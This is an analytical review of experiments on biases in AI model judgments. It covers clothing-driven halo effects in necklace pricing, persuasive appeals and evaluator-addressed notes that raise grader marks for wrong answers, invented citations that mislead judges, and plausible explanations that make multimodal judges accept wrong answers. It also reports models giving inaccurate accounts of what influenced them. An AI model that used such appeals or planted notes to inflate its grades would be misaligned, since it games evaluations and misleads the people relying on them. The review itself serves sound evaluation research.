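The true price makes the results look more dramatic than they are. Claude's price in the formal photograph was nearly 26 times what the necklace had cost, but most of the gap was already there when the necklace lay flat. The total can be split into two parts:

formal price / receipt price = (flat price / receipt price) × (formal price / flat price)

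Claude's formal price was 25.7 times the receipt price, which is a baseline overestimate of 7.8 multiplied by a context effect of 3.30. The baseline has nothing to do with the blazer or the wall, so only the context effect could be a halo effect. Kimi's formal price was 42.8 times the receipt price, a figure Lee had earlier publicised as "43×". Kimi's baseline was 18.7 and its context effect was 2.28, so the formal setting affected Kimi less than it affected Claude.

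The baseline overestimate may not be much of an error either. The models couldn't tell from a photograph that someone had found the necklace on Temu for $2.43. Lee thought shops might plausibly sell such a chain for $15 to $40, and every estimate from Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok fell within that range when the necklace lay flat.

### Descriptions without a picture

Lee also replaced the photographs with written descriptions of the clothing and setting. All six models gave a higher price with the formal description than with the yard description, including GPT-4o, which had refused most of the images, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which received no images. The ratio of the formal price to the yard price ranged from 2.2 for DeepSeek to 3.9 for GPT-4o. Claude's ratio was 2.44, with prices of $46.30 for the formal description and $19.00 for the yard description.

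An association between words such as "tailored" and high prices therefore seems enough to produce a shift. But the descriptions weren't perfectly matched, since the formal one mentioned drop earrings and the yard one hoops. A model given only a description also has more reason to rely on the clothes, because it can't examine the necklace. The written test is good evidence of how the shift might arise but weaker evidence that the shift is a mistake.

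Lee infers that cropping the photograph would not solve the problem, because the effect doesn't depend on the image. But if the clothing is visible only in the photograph, cropping it out removes the information that triggers the association. The results do suggest that anyone who crops the photograph should also check the item's written description for similar cues.

### Telling the model to ignore the clothes

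Another version of the task added an instruction for the models to disregard the clothing and setting. The table gives the ratio of the formal price to the yard price. The last column is the ratio with the instruction divided by the ratio without it, so a value below 1 means the instruction reduced the effect.

| Model | Without the instruction | With it | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
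| Claude Fable 5 | 3.32 | 2.58 | 0.77 (0.65 to 0.91) |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 1.14 (0.90 to 1.45) |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 0.76 (0.45 to 1.32) |
| Kimi K3 | 3.57 | 3.02 | 0.85 (0.50 to 1.42) |

Only Claude improved reliably with the instruction, and it was still strongly affected. At its ratio of 2.58, a necklace priced at $20 in the yard photograph would be priced at about $52 in the formal one. The intervals for Grok and Kimi are wide enough that the instruction might have helped them considerably or made them worse.

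Lee gave the instruction in both conditions, so a general change in generosity would largely cancel out in the ratio. Huang and colleagues did not do this when they tested a warning.

Lee also labelled the photograph as coming from either a company website or a personal social media account. The label made no statistically significant difference, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. GPT-5.6's prices were 34% higher with the company label, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

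### What the models said about their prices

After each estimate, Lee asked the model which visual cues it had used. A keyword search found references to clothing or setting in 98% of Claude's answers and 72% of GPT-5.6's, the highest and lowest of the four. But the search also counted words such as "background" and "lighting", and it flagged 40% to 90% of the answers about the necklace lying flat, where there was no clothing to mention.

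In later, separate conversations, Lee showed Claude, GPT-5.6 and GPT-4o the formal photograph and one of the other two with a wearer. Lee then told them the true prices and that the necklace was the same in both photographs, and asked whether they would have given a different number if the person had been dressed differently. The answer was yes in all 24 conversations with Claude, 69% of those with GPT-5.6 and 18% of those with GPT-4o.

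These answers don't measure influence. By the time they were asked, the models had information that both photographs showed the same cheap necklace, so they could infer that something else might have affected their prices. A yes also doesn't show how large the effect was. GPT-4o's low figure is particularly hard to interpret because most of its conversations began with a refusal to give a price.

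In the conversations that paired the formal and party photographs, Claude gave both necklaces almost the same price, with an average ratio of 0.97. Yet it said every time that a different outfit would have changed the price. A third outfit might have, but Claude can't have been reporting a difference between those two prices. A model's admission that it was influenced is therefore no more reliable than its failure to mention any influence, so experimenters have to compare the prices.

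Seeing two photographs in one conversation also seems to have reduced the effect. Claude's formal price was 1.48 times its yard price, compared with 3.32 times in separate conversations. The model may have used its first price as a starting point for the second. This makes the two estimates more consistent, but if the first is too high, the second may be too.

### Is clothing fair evidence of price?

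People in tailored blazers probably wear more expensive jewellery, on average, than people in recycling yards. A model that can't tell from a photograph whether a chain is solid gold or plated might reasonably take the wearer into account.

Suppose two kinds of necklace, one worth $10 and the other $200, look identical in photographs. If 30% of the people in blazers and 10% of the people in old work shirts wear the expensive kind, the average necklace is worth $67 in the first group and $29 in the second. An appraiser who knew these shares would be right to price a necklace worn with a blazer 2.3 times as high. A ratio of this size therefore doesn't prove a halo effect unless we have some idea of how much clothing reveals about jewellery, which Lee did not measure.

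This defence is weaker when the model is told to ignore the clothing and price the necklace alone. A model that still relies on the blazer is not following the instruction, even if the inference might otherwise be sensible. Claude's ratio of 2.58 with the instruction is therefore better evidence of a halo effect than its original 3.32. But the necklace may have looked better in the formal photograph, perhaps because of the light. When Claude saw two of the photographs together, it never recognised the necklaces as the same. It said either that they were different or that it couldn't tell.

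A stronger test would edit a single photograph to change only the clothes, and would include a close-up of the maker's mark with the material legible. The clothes would then add little information about the necklace, so any large difference in price would be hard to justify.

Lee had no human comparison, so running the same test with people would show whether the models do any worse than human appraisers. *The model effect* (Hur and Burechittinanta, 2026) reports a similar effect in four studies, where people rated clothes more favourably when an attractive person wore them, even when told to judge only the clothes. However, the studies measured how pleasant the clothes seemed, which can differ from how expensive they look.

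Clothing would also become worse evidence if sellers knew that models responded to it. Someone selling a $2.43 necklace can borrow a blazer for the photograph, and if enough sellers did so, models could no longer use blazers to tell expensive jewellery from cheap.

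## Persuasive wording in answers that a model grades

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding persuasive sentences to wrong solutions of mathematics problems raises the marks that judge models give them. Mathematics suits this test because a competent judge can find the mistake in the working without relying on the writer's claims about it.

### Seven kinds of appeal

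Hwang and colleagues took up to 100 problems from each of six benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to university level. Only 40 came from AMC, a set of competition problems. They instructed GPT-4o to write solutions with errors in calculation, logic or notation and not to hint at the errors. Fourteen judge models gave each solution a single mark from 0 to 5, covering correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, without explaining it.

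In the control condition, the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In the other conditions, the solution also contained one of seven appeals:

- Consistency: the writer claims that the judge has approved of similar solutions before.
- Majority: the writer claims that most people agree with the solution.
- Flattery: the writer praises the judge's expertise.
- Reciprocity: the writer points to the care taken over the solution and asks for fair treatment in return.
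- Pity: the writer mentions effort, hardship or limited ability.
- Authority: the writer claims that an expert has checked the solution.
- Identity: the writer claims that a logical model would naturally approve of the solution.

Some of the appeals also describe the solution. The pity sentences mostly concede that it may have flaws, which is true and gives the judge a reason to check it more closely. The reciprocity sentences describe the working as clear or well organised, and clarity was one of the marking criteria. A judge that gives a higher mark after reading them may be accepting this description rather than responding to the appeal to reciprocity.

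### A rise of 8%

Hwang and colleagues report each result as a percentage of the original mark:

change = 100 × (mark with the appeal − mark without it) / mark without it

For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the AMC solutions an average of 3.88 without an appeal and 4.19 with an appeal to consistency, a rise of 0.31 points, or 8.0% of the original mark. The same rise in points is a larger percentage when the original mark is lower. Qwen2.5 72B's rise from 2.62 to 2.76 on another benchmark counts as 5.4%, although it is only 0.14 points.

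The abstract gives 8% as the upper limit of the average inflation. That figure matches the largest rise in the main results, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo on AMC and is based on 40 problems. The main results cover four judges (Qwen2.5 14B and 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), six benchmarks and seven appeals, for a total of 168 comparisons. In 98 of these, the mark changed by 2% or less. Only nine rises exceeded 5%, and seven of those came from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

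| Appeal | Comparisons in which the mark rose, out of 24 | Mean change when it rose | Mean change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues publish the first two columns of figures. The last column averages all the changes in their results, including the falls. Averaging only the rises overstates the effect of every appeal. If an appeal had no effect, and marks happened to rise by 1% in half the comparisons and fall by 1% in the other half, the mean among the rises would still be +1%. For consistency and reciprocity, leaving out the falls makes little difference, because nearly every mark rose. For majority and pity, it hides a fall in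 the average mark. Across all seven appeals, marks rose by about 1% on average.

The direction of the changes is better evidence than their size. An appeal with no effect should raise the mark in about 12 of 24 comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain increases in 23 or 22 of them, even though the comparisons share problems and judges.

However, as in the hiring experiments, the control condition had no neutral text. The experiment also does not show that the persuasive tone matters, since *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports similar average shifts from ordinary explanations and deliberate persuasion.

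GPT-4o's results don't fit the conclusion that every judge is vulnerable. The marks it gave rose in only 14 of 42 comparisons and fell by 0.7% on average. Appeals to the majority lowered them on all six benchmarks, by between 2.6% and 6.5%. Hwang and colleagues say that an ideal judge might penalise attempts at manipulation, and GPT-4o's marks look more like such penalties than like gullibility. The exceptions were reciprocity, which raised its marks on five benchmarks, and consistency, which raised them on four.

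### Wrong solutions that already scored well

The judges gave wrong solutions high marks even without persuasive appeals. Across the six benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them an average of 4.15 out of 5 and GPT-4o gave them 3.05. The difference between the two judges, about 1.1 points, is over three times the largest gain from an appeal in the main results.

Some of this generosity may be fair. Under the prompt, a single mark covered correctness, clarity and completeness, so a clear solution with one arithmetic slip might deserve a 3. Human reviewers checked only that the reasoning was coherent, easy to follow and inoffensive, and did not check whether GPT-4o had made a mistake.

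Other tests also suggest that judge models are bad at catching errors. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, had 14 models assess feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect.

Hwang and colleagues included no correct solutions in the marking test, so it is unclear whether the appeals would also raise the marks of correct solutions. If the appeals raised every mark equally, a student who used one would still gain an advantage over a student who did not, but when both used one, the judge would be no worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

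### Larger judges, paired appeals and pairwise choices

Larger judges were not reliably harder to persuade. The Qwen2.5 family shows this best because it has five sizes. These are the average changes for an appeal to consistency over the six benchmarks:

| Parameters | 1B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | +3.7% | +8.5% | +7.9% | +2.4% | +4.0% |

Llama 3.1 70B raised its marks in 25 of 42 comparisons, and the 8B version did so in 18. GPT-4o also raised its marks more often than GPT-4o mini (14 times against 11), but both lowered their marks on average, so it would be misleading to call GPT-4o easier to persuade. The largest change was in Llama 3.2 1B, which raised its AMC marks by 52.9% after an appeal to authority. The same appeal raised its marks on the other five benchmarks by no more than 5.2%, so the AMC result may be due to something peculiar to the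 40 problems in that set.

Combining two appeals had a much larger effect on Qwen2.5 14B than using one. An appeal to consistency raised its marks by 2.4% on average and an appeal to identity by 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%, about twice the sum. Hwang and colleagues report only the ten most effective of the 21 possible pairs, so the typical pair must have had a smaller effect. Two appeals also add more text than one, which may explain part of the difference.

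In a pairwise test, Qwen2.5 14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, in both orders, and could declare a tie. Without an appeal, the first set of solutions won 36% of comparisons, the second set won 41%, and 23% were ties. When only the first set contained an appeal to consistency, that set won 42%, the second set won 40.5%, and ties fell to 17.5%. Nearly all of the first set's net gain came from ties. The appeal seems to have helped most where the judge had no clear preference, which is less alarming than reversing a firm verdict but could still decide a close contest. The paper reports that six of seven appeals raised the first set's win rate, but its table omits flattery and shows rises for five of the remaining six, with pity lowering the win rate slightly.

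### Warning the grader

Hwang and colleagues also told Qwen2.5 14B to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution's quality. On the MATH benchmark, this partly reduced the effects of appeals to consistency and pity, but not those of appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before giving a mark tended to increase the bias, because the judge often worked the persuasive language into its reasoning.

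This judge was a poor choice for testing a remedy. With the ordinary prompt, none of the seven appeals raised its MATH marks by more than 1.8%, and identity and reciprocity raised them by only 0.7% and 0.5%. With 100 problems, it would be hard to tell whether a warning had removed so small an effect. The appeals had much larger effects on the Qwen models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, so those models would have been better choices.

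### A neutral truth against a persuasive falsehood

In other experiments, the judge must choose between a true answer and a persuasive false one. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally. Another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, within the same word limit and without admitting doubt. Neither could reply to the other. A third copy read both answers in random order, chose the one it considered correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

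The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence:

confidence-weighted rate = total confidence in the wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

They calculate confidence by dividing the judge's own rating by 5 and multiplying the result by the probability that the model assigns to the more likely of the two verdicts. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

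Suppose a judge decides four debates and gets one wrong, so its override rate is 25%. If its confidence is 0.9 in the wrong verdict and 0.5 in each of the others, the weighted rate is 0.9 / 2.4, or 37.5%. If its confidence is 0.2 in the wrong verdict and 0.8 in each of the others, the weighted rate is 0.2 / 2.6, or about 8%. The weighting therefore distinguishes a judge that is confidently wrong from one that is nearly guessing.

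The experiment tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using ten word limits for the answers, from 30 to 300 words. Most models had their lowest weighted rates at 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers contain too little detail to expose the falsehood and that longer ones leave more room for rhetoric. Phi-4 14B remained fairly confident even when it was wrong.

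The override rate counts every wrong verdict, including those the judge would have reached if both answers had been neutral, so despite its name it does not measure how often persuasion overrides the truth. For example, one question asks for the name of a historic Spanish football club that begins with "Real". The correct answer is Real Union and the false one is Real Madrid. A small model that has never learned about Real Union may well choose Real Madrid even if the argument for it is neutral. To isolate the effect of persuasion, one would have the model explain both answers neutrally and subtract the error rate in that condition from the override rate.

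A judge's existing beliefs can also outweigh good rhetoric. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that models rated bare assertions that agreed with their training above well-made arguments for the other side, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. A model that has learned a myth may therefore choose it without any persuasion, while one that has learned the truth may resist a strong argument against it.

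### Citations and assertive wording with 2026 judges

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ran a similar contest with newer judges. They also took questions from TruthfulQA and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the answers. In one set of 500 pairs, the false answer was assertive and the true one hesitant. In another, the false answer had invented citations and scholarly jargon, while the true one was plain. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the true answer. The warning named the cue that might mislead the judge. In the self-review, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for that bias and decided again.

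| Judge | Assertive falsehood | Assertive, with warning | Invented citations | Citations, with warning | Citations, after self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

Assertive wording hardly misled Claude Opus 4.6, but invented citations misled it much more often. Yin and colleagues did not report how often the judges were right about the unaltered answers. However, both sets of questions come from the same source, so Claude's 99% accuracy on the set with assertive wording suggests that it could answer most of the questions in the set with citations, and that the citations caused most of its errors there. The citations reduced Gemma's accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing. A model without a search tool can't always rule out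 that a cited study exists, so some deference to citations might be reasonable, but less so on questions that the model can answer correctly without them.

The warnings appear to work far better here than in the mathematics test, but the citations were always attached to the false answer, so a judge that voted against every citation would score 100%. A fair test would include pairs in which the true answer has the citations, to check that the warning doesn't make the judge reject it. Self-review has the same problem when the judge is told which bias to look for. When Claude had to look for systematic bias without being told which type, its accuracy on the citation pairs rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%. A warning about professional formatting slightly lowered all three judges' accuracy on pairs where the false answer was better formatted.

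*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including authority and assertiveness, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of these biases.

Still newer judges resist some crude additions very well. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) appended text to the wrong answer in pairs from two benchmarks and counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts changed. An assertion that the answer was correct changed 0.4% of GPT-5.6's verdicts, 1.1% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 5.0% of Claude Haiku 5.5's. A note addressed to the evaluator, which is closer to instruction than persuasion, changed at most 2.3% for any of the three, but 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A school that uses a cheap grader therefore can't rely on the results for expensive ones.

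Subramanian's test did not use the appeals that Hwang and colleagues tested. It also used pairwise choices, which can miss small shifts, instead of marks out of five. An appeal to consistency might still slightly raise the marks GPT-5.6 gives to wrong solutions.

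## Plausible explanations attached to wrong answers about images

Unlike the appeals in the mathematics test, an explanation gives a judge a reason to think that an answer is right. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of explanations using questions about pictures. In their benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), the judge can see the picture, so it can in principle check the explanation against it.

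### One answer, with and without reasons

The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini got 96 wrong and 84 right. Fourteen judge models then received each picture, question and answer, without a reference answer. Six were commercial models from Google and OpenAI, and eight were open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and Cai and colleagues counted the two "incorrect" verdicts as rejections.

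The picture, question and answer stayed the same in every condition. Only the text that came with the answer changed:

- No explanation: the judge sees the answer alone.
- Plain justification: GPT-5.4 mini explains in 80 to 100 words why this is the answer.
- Step-by-step reasoning: the judge sees the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote when it first produced the answer.
- Persuasion: GPT-5.4 mini rewrites that reasoning with one of 41 techniques, such as threats, compliments or expert endorsement.
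- Empty text: a passage mentions "key visual elements" and careful analysis but nothing specific to the picture.
- Mismatched explanation: the reasoning comes from another question in the same domain.

In one example, the question is which country has the second-lowest GDP per person at the end of a chart, and the answer being judged is Ethiopia. The plain justification is that Pakistan's line ends lowest, with Ethiopia's just above it. The mismatched explanation is about the burden of disease in Tajikistan.

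Cai and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly when it could reason at length, but they turned the judges' reasoning off or set it to the lowest available level. When the judges answered the questions themselves, they averaged 52.1%. GPT-5.4 scored only 58.9%, presumably because it could no longer reason at length. The main results therefore describe verdicts reached with little or no reasoning on questions that most of the judges found hard.

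### Fewer rejections of every kind

The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The correct rejection rate, the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected, fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain justification, 13.8 with step-by-step reasoning and 12.5 with persuasion. Cai and colleagues call this plausibility capture, meaning that a coherent explanation makes the judge more willing to accept the answer it supports. The open models' rates fell by about 20 points on average. The rates of four of the six commercial models fell by 4 to 13 points, and the other two models became better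 at rejecting wrong answers.

GPT-5.4 mini, which had written the answers, rejected only 17.7% of the wrong ones even without an explanation, so its rate could not fall much further. The effect doesn't depend on GPT-5.4 mini being the author, because the correct rejection rate of eight judges also fell, from 42.2% to 29.5%, when Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the answers and the reasoning.

Explanations also overturned confident verdicts. When shown an explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one, and called 23% "definitely correct". Some of these verdicts would have changed anyway, because Cai and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and some judges' verdicts vary from run to run. With the empty text, judges accepted 10% of the answers they had firmly rejected, so the explanations seem to have reversed a little over a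 quarter of these rejections.

The plain justification had its largest effect on images that tend to make models hallucinate. Correct rejection fell by 20.9 points on these images, compared with 8.2 on charts and 9.4 on medical images. Perhaps a confident description of an absent object is harder to dismiss than a misread line on a chart, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Rhetoric added nothing to a justification

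Surprisingly, deliberate persuasion lowered correct rejection no more than a plain justification did. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each technique's explanations contained, on a scale from 1 to 5, and found zero correlation between these ratings and the fall in correct rejection. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered correct rejection by 15.2 points, while packing in information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. A positive emotional appeal had the smallest effect, at 9.1 points.

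But the ratings for the techniques ran only from about 1.8 to 3.0, against 1.5 for the plain justifications, so none of the explanations was dominated by rhetoric. Each persuasive text also kept the evidence from the original reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that a little rhetoric adds nothing once a judge has a coherent justification. It doesn't show what rhetoric would do alone, which the mathematics test came closer to measuring with its seven appeals.

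### Poor discrimination or a lower bar

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, can show whether the explanations made it harder for the judges to tell right answers from wrong ones or only made them more likely to accept both.

We can model the judge as giving every answer a private score for how right it looks and accepting those that score above a certain bar. The scores of the wrong answers form a bell curve, and those of the right answers form another with the same spread but a higher average. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the bar is below the midpoint, so the judge leans towards accepting.

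Nobody can observe these scores, but the two rejection rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

d' = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its average, so z(0.5) is 0, and about 16% lies more than one standard deviation below it, so z(0.16) is about −1. Here is the calculation for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model:

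| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 40.6% | 17.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 20.7% | 4.8% |
| z for wrong answers | −0.24 | −0.93 |
| z for right answers | −0.82 | −1.67 |
| d' | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| c | −0.53 | −1.30 |

When answers came with a plain justification, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected fewer than half as many wrong answers as it did without a justification. It had lowered its threshold for accepting an answer from about half a standard deviation below the midpoint to 1.3 below. Its d', which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, rose slightly.

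Most of the other judges did the same. The three kinds of plausible explanation lowered c by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, and c fell for 12 of the 14 judges. The average change in d' was between +0.04 and +0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

That does not show that discriminability stayed the same. For the plain justification, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d' runs from −0.16 to +0.26. The average d' without an explanation is about 0.61, based on the published rejection rates, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about two-fifths. The evidence for a lower bar for accepting answers is much stronger than the evidence that nothing else changed.

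The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same spread. Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that researchers had not yet used models that allow unequal spreads to study language models. JUPE's four verdicts are detailed enough to try this, but the published analysis reduces them to acceptance and rejection.

### Why accuracy hides the change

Averaged over the judges, accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. A developer who looked only at this figure would conclude that explanations hardly matter. Accuracy combines the two kinds of answer:

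accuracy = share of wrong answers × their rejection rate + share of right answers × their acceptance rate

When a judge becomes more lenient, it accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones. JUPE contains almost equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so the two effects on overall accuracy nearly cancel.

Gemma 3 27B even became more accurate when the answers came with step-by-step reasoning. Without an explanation, it rejected 39 of the 96 wrong answers and accepted 56 of the 84 right ones, for 95 correct verdicts. With the reasoning, it rejected 31 and accepted 76, for 107. Its d' also rose, so the reasoning did help it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But anyone relying on it to catch mistakes would have been worse off, because it caught eight fewer.

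The share of right answers can determine whether a plain justification appears to raise or lower the judges' accuracy. At the judges' average rejection rates, accuracy would rise from about 73% to 82% if 90% of the answers were right, but fall from about 46% to 35% if only 10% were.

An earlier experiment without pictures shows this effect. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judge models assess answers from Qwen3-8B, with and without its reasoning. When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6% on a set of school arithmetic problems, where 94% of the answers were right. On a set of factual questions, where only 23.2% of the answers were right, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 58.2% to 33.2%. The reasoning made the judge more lenient on both sets, so that it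 accepted 99% of the arithmetic answers and 88% of the factual ones.

### Strong judges that became stricter

Tu and colleagues also report that stronger judges could use the reasoning to find errors. On the factual questions, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tu and colleagues don't use signal detection measures, but we can calculate them from the published figures. Each cell in the table gives the value without the reasoning, then with it.

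| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Claude and DeepSeek rejected more wrong answers, but they also rejected many more right ones, and neither had a higher d'. Their accuracy seems to have improved mainly because they became stricter on a set in which more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. There were only 116 right answers, so the small falls in d' may be due to chance, but the figures give no evidence that these two judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

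The strictness may come from the style of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's reasoning reads like thinking aloud, with remarks such as "But I need to make sure" that a judge might take as signs of doubt, while JUPE's explanations are short and tidy. Tu and colleagues found that every judge they tested became more likely to accept the answer when DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the reasoning. They suggest that its reasoning looked more convincing even when the answer was wrong.

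### Should an explanation make acceptance more likely?

Some of the extra acceptance might be justified, since an explanation can be evidence for an answer. For example, a description of a medical scan might help a judge that can't read the scan itself.

On average, d' did not rise clearly. It should have if the judges had learned much about which answers were right, because they would have accepted right answers more often without accepting so many more wrong ones. Every answer in JUPE, right or wrong, has an explanation, so having one is no evidence that the answer is right.

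A lower bar can still be reasonable if the judge has grounds to believe that most answers are right. If wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the best position for the bar is:

best c = ln(share of wrong answers / share of right answers) / d'

Without an explanation, Qwen3-VL-8B's threshold for accepting an answer would have been best if 58% of the answers were right. With a plain justification, that figure rose to 72%. The true share was 47%, so the judge was already too lenient and became more lenient with a justification. It had no way to determine the true share, and in ordinary use a higher estimate might be sensible. But JUPE's justifications gave no good reason to raise the estimate, because the writer was told to defend whatever answer it received.

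The empty-text control made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, so extra words alone don't explain the acceptance. Its mention of "moderate confidence" may have made them a little warier. The mismatched-explanation control raised c by 0.95, more than twice as much as the plausible explanations had lowered it, so the judges were evidently checking whether the explanations fitted the question.

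The mismatched explanation also made the judges reject 54.0% of the right answers, up from 23.3%. Their task was only to decide whether the final answer was correct, and the answer had not changed. An irrelevant explanation may be a reason to distrust its writer, but the judges could look at the picture. Rejecting a right answer because of a bad explanation is much the same mistake as accepting a wrong answer because of a good one.

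Similarly, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. They point out that sound reasoning usually leads to a right answer, but faulty reasoning can too. They also doubt that a model can judge the reasoning behind an answer if it can't judge the answer itself, since reasoning contains more steps to check.

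JUPE lacks a control between the two extremes. An accurate description of the picture that argues for no answer would show whether judges respond to the support for the answer or only to text about the right picture.

### Questions the judges could answer themselves

Cai and colleagues also added 70 easy questions and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to them. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 83.7% of the wrong answers when given no explanation, but about 77% when given a persuasive one.

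Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, yet its correct rejection rate fell by 6.2 points. The fall is hard to explain as learning from evidence, since the model could find the right answer without help. The average fall on the easy set was only about half as large as on the main set, so being able to answer the question seems to protect a judge somewhat. The easy set did not include plain justifications, or the right answers needed to calculate d'.

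Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found a similar gap between what judges can see and how they judge. Their judges chose between two answers to a question about a picture. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. The better answer was that the picture doesn't show it, while the other gave an invented name, supposedly carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although it had correctly answered that the name was not visible when asked directly.

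Most of the judges that Zou and colleagues tested were over 50 points less accurate when people had preferred the less informative answer than when they had preferred the more informative one. The gap was still 26 to 46 points after the researchers made the two answers equally long. Some of it may come from judges following instructions, because common judging prompts ask for depth and detail as well as accuracy.

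Removing the picture barely affected these judges. On one of the two benchmarks, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 66.5% of the time with the picture and 65.5% without it. JUPE's judges relied on the picture more. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with a blank image, d' fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition. The difference may arise because the wording of two answers can reveal which one people preferred, while a judge that sees only one answer has fewer such clues.

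### Two judges that rejected more

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the exceptions. Gemini's correct rejection rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7% with plausible explanations. Its threshold for accepting an answer rose by about the same amount with the empty text, so it seems to have become slightly stricter with any text, regardless of content. It also reacted least to the mismatched explanations. Without explanations, it was already the best of the 14 models at telling right answers from wrong ones, which may be why it relied on explanations less.

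With a plain justification, Luna's correct rejection rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, it rejected fewer right answers than before, and its d' rose by 0.50. Luna seems to have learned from the explanation, but that may not account for the whole gain, because its d' also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, which contained nothing to learn from.

Chance may explain part of Luna's improvement. Its d' without an explanation was 0.17, among the lowest of the 14, and with so few questions the standard error is about 0.2. If that figure was low by chance, almost any second measurement would look like an improvement. Luna also ran at a temperature of 1, which makes a model's output vary between runs, while most of the judges ran at 0. Running Luna several times in each condition would show how much of the rise was real.

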